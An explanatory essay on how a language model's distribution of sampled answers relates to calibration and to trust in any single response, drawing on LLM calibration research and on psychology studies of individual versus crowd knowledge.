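# Calibrated in aggregate but not per sample: what a language model's spread of answers says about any one response

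## Sampled answers, stated confidence and calibration

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose someone asks a model the same factual question 100 times, each time in a new conversation. Seventy responses give answer A, twenty give B and ten give C, and every response states its answer as plain fact.

Anyone who reads all 100 responses learns that the model usually answers A and sometimes gives one of two other answers. An ordinary user reads only one response, which could be one of the seventy or one of the ten, and the tone is the same either way. How much has that user learned about whether the answer is right?

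Calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. Research on it mostly covers large sets of responses to large sets of questions, but a user has one response to one question. Applying findings about the set to that one response takes several steps, which are easy to conflate, partly because "confidence" and "in aggregate" each have more than one meaning.

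### Where the spread of answers comes from

A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. An unlikely draw early on can lead to a different answer.

A finished response is therefore one sample from an answer distribution, which is the probability of the model giving each possible answer to a fixed prompt. There are far too many possible texts to add up their probabilities directly, so researchers estimate the distribution by running the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. The 70/20/10 split is a slightly rough estimate of this kind, because in 100 samples, an answer with a true probability of 70% will usually appear between 61 and 79 times.

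The split also depends on a setting called temperature (T), which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. It raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. Suppose the answer depends on a single token, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At T = 0.5 these become about 91%, 7% and 2%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so all 100 responses should be A. The 70% therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the settings, and lowering the temperature can make the responses unanimous without giving the model any new information.

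Developers' control over temperature varies by model. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for developers using Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists a range from 0 to 1 and a default of 1. Developers can largely no longer choose the temperature for newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature out of their requests, and the service returns an error for some values.

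Even at temperature 0, a model can give different responses to the same prompt. In an experiment for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts, the most common of them 78 times. The texts differed because servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. With software that removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents the same sensitivity to rounding, especially in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought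 before the final answer. Small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change the accuracy.

The Feynman texts also show why counting distinct answers can be hard. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of his birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". These count as the same answer if the question was which city he was born in, but only "Queens, New York" answers the question of which borough.

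Researchers deal with this by sorting responses into semantic classes, groups of differently worded responses that give the same answer. For non-mathematical questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used a second language model to do the sorting. It reduced full-sentence responses to a short answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both became "Paris", and then judged whether two short answers meant the same thing, as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" do. For mathematics, they could mostly compare the final numbers or expressions directly. Sorting mistakes can distort the percentages. If one answer is accidentally split into two classes, an answer given 70% of the time might be counted as two answers, at 40% and 30%.

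### Three things people call "the model's confidence"

The answer distribution is the whole 70/20/10 split. The sampling confidence of an answer is the share of samples that give it, which is 70% for A and 10% for C. Stated confidence is the certainty a response expresses about its own answer, as a number or in hedging words. In the opening example, sampling confidence ranges from 10% to 70%, while stated confidence is near the maximum in all 100 responses.

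Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, make a related distinction between uncertainty and confidence. They use "uncertainty" for how widely a model's answers spread, which does not depend on which answer one picks. They use "confidence" for a score given to one answer, meant to estimate the probability that it is correct. Sampling confidence is a candidate for such a score, but its definition does not involve correctness, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call the share of the most common answer "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity".

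Language models usually state their confidence only when asked or trained to. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with a line such as "Confidence: Medium" or a percentage. They compared this with two measures from the model's token probabilities, the probability of the answer text itself and the probability of the word "True" when the model then labels its answer true or false. The first measure has the paraphrase problem again, because a claim with many possible wordings can have a low probability in each of them even when their combined probability is high.

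*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a more recent prompt, which gives a model its own earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. "No chance" covers 0 to 10%, "Likely" 60 to 70% and "Almost certain" 90 to 100%. For a response giving A, the model would match the answer's share of the samples by choosing "Likely" or the next phrase up, "Very good chance". For a response giving C, it would have to choose "Really unlikely" or lower, even though it had just given that answer. Agreement between stated confidence and sampling confidence is called faithfulness, whether the answer is true or false.

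A model's stated probability can differ from the frequencies in its sampled answers, even when the model has been given the correct probability. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model repeated this probability correctly when asked, but its simulated tosses did not match it.

### Calibration, with a small example

Let S be the confidence attached to an answer, from whatever source. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t between 0 and 1,

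Pr(answer is correct | S = t) = t.

A model is calibrated if 70% of its answers with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten predictions at confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right and three are wrong, but miscalibrated if only four are right.

A single answer cannot meet the definition of calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) considers two predictions with a confidence of 0.7, one wrong and one right. The wrong one is off by 0.7 and the right one by 0.3. Neither error could be zero, because a wrong answer counts as 0 and a right one as 1. The errors cancel only across many answers.

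To check calibration, researchers sort questions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Plotted against each other, these give a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Take 100 invented questions, each asked many times:

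| Share of samples giving the top answer | Questions | Top answer right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 10 points |

The first point is on the diagonal and the other two are below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

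ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

n(b) is the number of questions in bin b, N is the total number of questions, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The table gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) points out that a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a striking point may rest on only a few. A low ECE also does not mean that confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. If every top answer in the table had a share of exactly 64%, the ECE would be zero, since 64 of the 100 are right, but right and wrong answers would have the same share. For this reason Lin and colleagues also report the Brier score, the mean squared error between confidence and correctness, which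 improves when a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The procedure for sampled answers is roughly the one Nakkiran and colleagues used in their experiments. They drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and grouped them into semantic classes. For each question, they used the share of responses in the most common class as the single confidence value and compared that class with the reference answer to get a single judgment of right or wrong.

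Wang and colleagues prove that when the same samples are used to pick the most common answer and to measure its share, the measured share is too high on average. For example, if a model is split evenly between two answers and is sampled only ten times, the leading answer's share will average about 62%, though the true figure is 50%. To avoid this, they choose the answer on one batch of samples and measure its share on another.

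### The top answer and the rest of the distribution

The table covers only the top answer. Calibration of the top answer is called confidence calibration in *Calibrate* (2022), and it is the weakest of the standard notions set out there. The strongest applies to the whole distribution. For example, it requires that among all questions with a 70/20/10 split, the leading answer is right 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%.

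The difference matters to a user who received answer B. Imagine 100 questions with that split, where the leading answer is right on 70. On the other 30, the second answer might be right 20 times and the third 10 times, as calibration of the whole distribution requires. Or the right answer to all 30 might be some answer D that the model never produces. The top answer is equally well calibrated in both cases, but B has a 20% chance of being right in the first and no chance in the second.

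Some notions of calibration are intermediate in strength. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) requires calibration among predictions that share both the confidence level and the predicted label, so that overconfidence on one label cannot offset underconfidence on another, and finds visibly more miscalibration on this stricter test. The strongest notion is mostly out of reach for language models. Nakkiran and colleagues, whose own results are about the top answer, regard it as too much to expect in general, and it would be computationally intractable even to estimate when there are many possible answers.

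### Two averages behind "in aggregate"

Calling a model calibrated in aggregate can involve two different averages, and the ECE that Wang and colleagues define takes both at once.

One average is taken over samples of the same question, which all have the same correct answer. In the opening example, 70 of the 100 responses are right if that answer is A, 20 if it is B, and none if it is D. More sampling can estimate each answer's share to any precision, but it will not show which answer is correct.

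The other average is taken over questions. If the top answer took 70% of the samples on each of 1,000 different questions, perhaps 700 of those answers would be right when checked against a reference. This 70% is how often top answers are right, whereas the 70% in the average over samples is how often one answer is repeated. The two figures are equal for a calibrated model, so they are easy to confuse.

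### From a calibrated model to one response

With the terms in place, the inference that would take a user from a calibrated model to a well-judged degree of trust in one response has three premises:

1. Over many questions, the model's sampled answers are calibrated. Answers that take 70% of the samples are right about 70% of the time.
2. This carries over to the question at hand. If A takes 70% of the samples on this question, then A has about a 70% chance of being right.
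3. The single response shows how common its answer is among the samples, so that a user who receives A can tell that it is the 70% answer, and a user who receives C that it is the 10% one.

If all three hold, the user can read one response and trust it about as much as it deserves.

The first premise has to be measured for each model, set of questions and choice of sampling settings. Developers seldom publish this measurement. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports on major models released since GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. The second premise applies a rate that holds across a set of questions to one question in the set, so its truth depends on what else the user knows about that question. For the third to be true, the text on the user's screen would have to convey the information through a number, a hedge or some other feature that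 differs between common answers and rare ones.

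## The psychologists' debate over individuals and crowds

Psychologists argued over a similar inference about people. In 2006, two researchers found that the typical answers of a large group matched the statistics of the real world, and they took this as evidence of what individuals know. Others replied that a group's answers could match those statistics even if each member knew almost nothing. The original data could not settle the matter because each person had answered each question only once.

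### Guessing a total from a part

For *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked undergraduates to guess a total from one piece of partial information. For example, the students guessed to what age a man who is now 18 will live, how much a film will earn if it has taken $10 million so far, and the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes. The other five domains were film running times, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns, terms in the US House of Representatives and time spent on hold to a box office. The researchers dropped a ninth domain, the length of marriages, because 52% of the students answered "forever".

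Each question had five versions with different numbers, and each student saw only one. One student might get the 18-year-old, and another a man of 39, 61, 83 or 96. Each domain had between 126 and 197 usable answers, or about 25 to 40 per version. The researchers took the median answer to each version and compared it with the best possible guess.

They worked out the best guess with Bayes' rule. Call the number in the question t and the unknown total T. Then

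p(T | t) ∝ p(t | T) × p(T).

The prior, p(T), is how common each total is. The likelihood, p(t | T), is the chance of meeting the man at age t if he will live to T. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that one is equally likely to meet him at any point in his life, so the likelihood is 1/T for every t up to T. The posterior, which is the probability of each possible total given the number in the question, is proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood. They used the posterior's median as the best guess, so the true total is as likely to be above the guess as below it.

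The best guess follows a different rule in each domain. Lifespans form roughly a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so for most ages the best guess is in the seventies, and for a man of 96 it is slightly above 96. Film earnings follow a power law, in which most films make little and a few make fortunes. The best guess for a film's total is about 1.5 times its earnings so far, so $6 million becomes $9 million and $40 million becomes $60 million. Applied to lifespans, that rule would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112. For the length of a pharaoh's reign, the rule is to add a fixed number of years to the reign so far.

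The true distributions came from public records, including 5,302 films and 619 cake recipes. In five domains, the students' medians were indistinguishable from the best guesses, with nothing adjusted to make them fit. The cake answers were also close, even though baking times don't follow a simple curve.

The students overestimated the pharaohs' reigns. A separate group of 35 students gave a median answer of 30 years for the typical reign, which is too long, and a prior built on that belief fitted the predictions well. For a pharaoh who has already reigned 11 years, the formula predicts a total of about 17.5 years with the true prior and about 23 with the students' belief. Time on hold had no agreed true distribution, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards from the answers to the prior that best explained them, which means those answers provide little evidence about accuracy.

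They concluded that people have priors "accurately calibrated to the statistics of relevant events in the world". The students' medians do fit such priors, but they don't show whether any individual student had one.

### Two memories per person

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) replied under the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, with a subtitle asking whether the wisdom belonged to individuals or crowds. They looked for the least a person could know while the group still produced those medians. Their model, Min-k, works like this:

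1. The person recalls k examples, drawn at random from the true distribution.
2. The person discards any example smaller than the number in the question.
3. The answer is the smallest example left.
4. If none is left, the person adds a fixed proportion g to the number in the question and answers (1 + g) × t.

With k = 2 and g = 0.3, someone who remembers one man who died at 70 and another who died at 89 will predict that a man of 18, 39 or 61 will die at 70. For a man of 83, the prediction is 89, because the first remembered man died younger than 83. Both remembered men died younger than 96, so the prediction for a man of 96 is 1.3 × 96, or 124.8 years. Someone else, who remembers deaths at 14 and 36, would predict that the 18-year-old will die at 36.

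Neither person knows even roughly how lifespans are distributed, but a crowd of such people does rather well. If the remembered lifespans come from a bell curve with mean 75 and standard deviation 16, the crowd's median answer for the 18-year-old is about 66, compared with a Bayesian best guess of about 71. Individual answers vary widely, with a tenth below 49 and a tenth above 83.

With two memories per person, Min-k came closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian model in five of the eight domains, according to the journal version of the paper. An earlier conference version from the same year has six of eight. There, the normalised error for cakes was 0.15 for Min-k and 0.38 for the Bayesian model, while for film running times the two were nearly level, at 1.00 and 1.06. (Lower is better.)

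Min-k did badly on lifespans, with an error of 1.25 against 0.26 for the Bayesian model. Nearly all of the error came from the question about the man of 96. Few people can remember anyone who lived longer, and without such a memory the model predicts 124.8. Min-k has one free parameter, g, which Mozer and colleagues had set at 0.3 to fit the data. Cutting it to 0.03 for lifespans alone reduced the error to 0.19, lower than the Bayesian model's. They justified the change by saying that everyone knows people rarely reach 125. That is reasonable, but it also assumes that each person knows something about the distribution beyond the two memories.

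Since both models can produce similar medians, Mozer and colleagues looked at how much individual answers varied. If people knew the true distribution and reported its median, everyone asked about the 18-year-old would say 71, apart from careless errors. If each person instead had two memories to go on, their answers should vary widely. Min-k would therefore fail if its simulated people disagreed more than real people did.

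They lacked the students' individual answers, so they used an estimate of how much the medians would vary if the experiment were repeated. This estimate tends to be larger when people disagree more. By this measure, the students varied at least as much as the simulated people, so Min-k passed.

The test was fair, but it could count against Min-k more easily than for it. Suppose each student knows the whole distribution of lifespans but answers with a random draw from the posterior instead of its median. For the 18-year-old, about a tenth of the answers would then fall below 50 and a tenth above 92, which is at least as much disagreement as Min-k predicts. Wide variation therefore rules out the possibility that every student accurately reports the same median, but it doesn't show whether the students lack knowledge of the distribution.

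Mozer and colleagues argued that two remembered examples per person were enough to explain the data. They did not object to sampling as such, and if the data had required 20 examples per person, they would have seen little difference from the Bayesian account.

### Turning answers into new questions

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) set out to test people one at a time. Simply asking each person more questions and fitting both models would have been awkward, because Min-k's predictions depend on which two examples a person remembers. It predicts very different answers for someone who remembers 14 and 36 than for someone who remembers 70 and 89. Choosing the two numbers that best fit each person would have given Min-k a great deal of freedom to match the data, while the Bayesian model had none.

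They used iterated learning instead, a procedure in which a person's answer determines the next question. If someone predicts that a man will live to 80, the next question about lifespans gives a random age between 0 and 80. That answer sets the range for the following question, and so on.

Under Min-k, this process soon settles on one answer. If the person who remembers 70 and 89 is first asked about a man of 83, they answer 89, so the next age is somewhere between 0 and 89. If that age is above 70, they answer 89 again. Eventually the age is 70 or below, and they answer 70. Every later age is then below 70, so the answer stays at 70. In simulations with two memories, between 94% and 100% of the chains had settled on a constant answer after ten rounds in five of the six domains analysed. In the sixth, film earnings, 77% had.

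If someone draws each answer from a Bayesian posterior, the answers don't settle on a single value. Suppose the person's prior matches real lifespans and the answers are already spread that way. Picking a random age below each answer creates the situation that the likelihood describes, so drawing a new total from the posterior gives the same spread of lifespans. Answers that are spread like the prior therefore stay that way from round to round, and under mild conditions the answers approach this spread from any starting point. After enough rounds, they show what the person believes about lifespans in general.

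The experiment had 35 participants, at universities in Australia and Louisiana. Each answered 20 questions in each of eight domains, 160 in all, shuffled together. Lewandowsky and colleagues left two domains out of the main analysis, waiting times and marriages, for want of a usable true distribution. The starting number stopped mattering within one to four rounds. For the last ten rounds, they measured how much each person's answer rose with the number in the question. A slope of zero means no change, as Min-k predicts for nearly everyone. They also compared the pooled answers with the predictions of each model:

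| Domain | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less (of 35) | Misfit of Bayesian model | Misfit of Min-k (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film earnings | 0.86 | 1 | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.82 | 3 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Lifespans | 0.22 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Cake baking times | 0.22 | 5 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Film running times | 0.13 | 16 | 10.7 | 18.6 |

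Most people did not settle on one answer. Flat slopes were most common for lifespans and film running times, but these two domains are weak evidence for Min-k, because the Bayesian best guess there also barely changes until the number in the question gets close to the average.

The Bayesian model's advantage in misfit is less even across domains. Its misfit averages 11.1 over the six domains, against 30.1 for Min-k, but much of that gap comes from film earnings, which are measured in millions of dollars. Without film earnings, the averages are about 6.4 and 11.1. Min-k did slightly better on poems and lifespans.

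The misfit columns again describe a group, because ten answers per person are too few to plot one person's distribution. Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore pooled the answers of all 35 people before comparing their distribution with the true one. The slopes do measure individuals, and they are strong evidence that most people do not rely on a small fixed set of memories. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that each person has roughly the right prior.

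### What the iterated experiment left open

People might turn a belief into an answer by drawing a value at random from the posterior or by always reporting its median, and the data from 2006 were consistent with both. The iterated experiment favours random drawing, because the theory guarantees that answers approach the prior only if people answer that way. Someone who always reported the median would never predict a lifespan much below 70, even though more than a quarter of the lifespans on that bell curve are shorter than 65.

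Lewandowsky and colleagues noted that an experimenter sees only people's answers and cannot observe the prior separately from the process that turns it into an answer. A slightly wrong prior combined with a different way of answering could therefore produce the same results. They concluded only that whatever people do is equivalent to having the right prior and sampling from the posterior.

Another possibility is that people remember many examples but retrieve only a few for each question. If they gave more weight to smaller examples in the right way, their answers would look like draws from the posterior, and this experiment could not distinguish them from full Bayesians. On any single question they would resemble the people in the Min-k model, because a couple of examples would produce the answer, but they would know far more. I think much of the disagreement goes away once we separate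 how many examples a person uses for one answer from how many they could have used.

Sampling from a belief also doesn't make it accurate. Lewandowsky's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, published by the Psychonomic Society, describes a later study in which Rachel Stephens and collaborators used the iterated procedure with Australian and Chinese participants. Both groups did well on questions about pharaohs. But the Chinese participants underestimated the length of Beijing bus routes, though they knew the system, and the Australians underestimated journeys in their own city. The suggested explanation is that people rarely count bus stops, so they have no numbers to recall and must construct an answer some other way.

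### When one sample is enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argued in *One and Done?* that answering from one or two draws can be sensible, even though it looks wasteful if people know a whole distribution.

They began with more evidence that it happens. In the 2006 data, the full spread of answers, and not just the median, closely matched the Bayesian posterior when they combined the domains, although the lifespan answers were more tightly bunched. They also described an analysis of more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. For each item, the share of people choosing a category was almost exactly what a Bayesian would get by averaging over every possible sorting rule. But each person's seven choices looked as if that person had adopted one rule, or a few, and different people had adopted different rules, so the averaging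 appeared only when everyone's choices were combined.

The argument about cost starts with a choice between two options. Let p be the probability that the likelier option is correct, according to everything the person knows. Someone who uses all of that knowledge picks this option and is right with probability p. Someone who draws one sample, and goes with whichever option it favours, is right with probability

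p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.7, a guess based on one sample is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a guess based on knowing p. A majority vote of three samples is right about 61% of the time. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, the average accuracy is 50% for a blind guess, 67% for one sample, 70% for three and 75% for knowing p. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over a blind guess.

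Samples also take time. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds to make as many decisions as possible, each taking one second and paying $1 if correct, with no penalty for mistakes. Blind guessing earns about $50. If drawing a sample before each decision takes another second, there is time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more than $50 and sampling would be a waste of time.

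If each sample takes a tenth of a second, taking one sample per decision leaves time for about 91 decisions and earns about $61. Taking three earns about $54, because the small gain in accuracy does not make up for the lost decisions. Vul and colleagues found that when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. More samples become worthwhile when each takes less time or when there are many options to choose from.

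Higher stakes should have the same effect, and some evidence suggests they do. Across 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur, people behaved as if they used more samples when there was more money to gain from doing so (correlation 0.61). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the number of samples was inferred from people's choices.

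The argument is an answer to the charge that relying on two samples cannot be Bayesian. It assumes, rather than shows, that people have accurate distributions to sample from. It is also about earnings over a long run of decisions. Anyone who has to rely on one particular answer at p = 0.7 still gets one with a 58% chance of being right, when a 70% chance was available.

### Second guesses from the same person

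A more direct way to find out whether someone knows more than a single answer shows is to ask again. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (also a co-author of the Min-k paper) did this in 2008 with 428 people. They asked eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess to each question, immediately for 255 people and three weeks later for the other 173.

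In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the mean squared errors:

| Timing of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging each person's two guesses cut the error of the first guess by about 8% in the immediate group and 18% in the delayed group. Since the second guesses were worse than the first, people had probably not looked up the answers in between. Vul and Pashler concluded that people draw their guesses from an internal probability distribution. The instruction to give a different answer complicates this conclusion a little because it forced people to vary their guesses, but variation alone would not have made the average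 more accurate, so the second guesses must have contained some information that the first ones lacked.

Other researchers had found smaller effects, and one unpublished attempt found no significant improvement on the first guess. Steegen and colleagues therefore registered their plan in advance and recruited more students, including 484 for the immediate condition. The average of the two guesses again beat either guess alone, with and without the three-week delay.

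*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses unusually good data to compare how useful such an inner crowd is with how useful it is to ask someone else. In 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain ran a competition in which visitors guessed the number of objects in a giant plastic champagne glass for a prize of €100,000. Visitors made about 1.2 million guesses, and each year some 60,000 people entered more than once.

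Averaging a person's guesses helped, but not by much. The average of five guesses from one person was about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.4 to 1.7 people, with the fractions interpolated between whole numbers of people. Ten guesses were equivalent to 1.6 to 2.0 people, and an unlimited number would have been equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.1. Part of this benefit came from people improving over the course of the competition. With that removed, the limit was about 1.5 people, so averaging one guess from each of two people was more accurate than averaging any number of guesses from one person.

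Each person tends to err in a particular direction. Someone who imagines the glass as fuller than it is will guess too high today and again next week. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the variance of these personal biases was about twice that of the random variation in one person's guesses. That random variation made up only about a third of the total variance among guesses, so anyone who used it to judge the likely error would have greatly underestimated it.

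Averaging two guesses made on the same occasion reduced the error by 16% to 18%, and averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. But people chose when to enter, so those who came back later may have differed in other ways. Entrants also had a reason to spread their guesses, since a second ticket with the same number would not have improved their chances of being closest. Their guesses may therefore have varied more than their beliefs did.

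### What one answer per person cannot settle

If 100 people each guess how long an 18-year-old will live, their guesses could be spread just like real lifespans for at least two reasons. Each person might have a good sense of how long people live and draw one value from it, or each might know of only one relative who died and give that person's age at death. Both groups could produce the same list of 100 guesses. Asking another 10,000 people of the same kind would give a smoother curve but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

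Asking the same 100 people many times would help distinguish those with a sense of the whole distribution from those with one relative in mind. Each person with a sense of the distribution would give varied answers that came to resemble it, while those thinking of one relative would keep repeating the same age. The group's answers can fit the distribution in either case, so telling the two kinds of people apart takes evidence from within individuals. That evidence must include a comparison with the truth, because the casino visitors and the bus passengers also gave varied answers, but around the wrong number.

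## When a model's sampled answers are calibrated

The first premise is that over many questions, an answer that takes 70% of a model's samples is right about 70% of the time. This is easier to check for a model than for a person, because a model can answer the same question 50 times without remembering its earlier answers. Nakkiran and colleagues checked it on dozens of models. The premise held for models that had only learned to predict text, as long as they answered straight away, but it often failed for the kinds of model people use in practice.

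### Models, questions and styles of answer

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. They then post-train it with example conversations, human feedback or reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Nearly all deployed models have gone through both stages.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

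Each prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths questions only, with a chain of thought before the answer. The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set.

The theory behind the experiments treats the sorting of responses into semantic classes as a function B, which assigns every possible text to one class. The probability of a class k is the total probability of the texts in it:

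π(k) = Σ p(z), summed over all texts z with B(z) = k.

If a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 20% and "The capital is Canberra" 10%, the Canberra class has a probability of 70%. As before, the top class's share is the model's confidence. The solved examples for the full-sentence style varied in structure so that the model would word the same answer in different ways and sorting answers into classes would matter.

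The calibration errors below come from a smoothed version of ECE, which compares confidence and accuracy over a sliding range of confidence levels instead of fixed bins. Its values can be interpreted much like those of ECE, so an error of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy typically differ by about two percentage points.

### Why predicting text could calibrate answers

A base model is trained to predict the next token, without an explicit objective for calibration. At each position in a text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The total penalty over a whole answer is small if the model gave that answer a high probability and large if it gave it a low one.

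Suppose that on a large group of questions, the model gives its top answer 70% of the time, but the top answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Now multiply the probability of every text that gives the top answer by about 0.64, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The top answer's share falls from 70% to 60%. Leaving out the part of the penalty that stays the same, the average penalty falls from

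−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

to

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673.

The penalty rises on the questions where the top answer is right, but it falls by more in total on the others. The average penalty is lowest when the share is 60%. An overconfident model could therefore predict text better by making one simple correction, which it ought to learn in training. An underconfident model could do so by making the opposite correction.

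The difficulty is that the correction applies to whole answers, while a model chooses one token at a time. Take the question about Australia, and suppose the model gives Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%. If the first token is "Canberra", the response will give the top answer, so the correction multiplies that token's probability by 0.64. If it is "Sydney", the response won't, and the factor is 1. After "The", either city could follow, and there is still a 70% chance of Canberra. The factor is then

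1 + (0.643 − 1) × 0.7 = 0.75.

After rescaling, "Canberra" becomes less likely as a first token, "Sydney" becomes more likely, and "The" stays where it was. (This makes the model worse on this particular question, since Canberra is right. The gain is in the average over all the questions with the same split.)

To work out these factors, the model must estimate how common its top answer will be before it writes anything and, at every later token, how likely the text so far is to end in that answer. It does not need to identify the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration wherever a base model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

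### What they proved and what they assumed

The argument has three steps, and the evidence for them differs:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model's top answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its average penalty | A theorem |
| Training leaves no such improvement unmade if the model could easily learn it | An assumption, with a theorem about a similar but weaker claim |
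| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | A theorem that a small addition to the model could make the correction, but no proof that training would find it |

The assumption in the middle row is plausible because developers of language models watch the penalty on text the model has not seen and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care about the number of errors, not the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this difference is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident while all the base language models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly.

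Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on the text the model was trained on, and base models are not trained only on school maths problems. Applying it to test questions means assuming that the model behaves as if it had been trained on each question set separately, which is more believable for ordinary trivia than for unusual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A model could be calibrated on general knowledge and still be confidently wrong on topics where many people are wrong.

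They also tested self-prediction more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to read a GSM8K question and immediately produce the final answers the model itself would give, in the same proportions. They did this for all three styles of answer, which gave 15 cases. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. Both prediction and calibration were poor in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

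The theory predicts this pattern, but 15 cases on one set of questions are not many, and much of the pattern is the difference between answering with and without a chain of thought. The test needs no answer key, so in principle it could indicate poor calibration on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Base models that answer directly

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a phrase or a sentence, and nearly all of them were, on all four question sets. These are the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on competition maths:

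| Model and training | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

When the base models answered directly, their confidence was within about three percentage points of their accuracy. The gap changed little when they answered in full sentences instead of phrases, which fits the idea that a model can predict its answer without predicting the wording.

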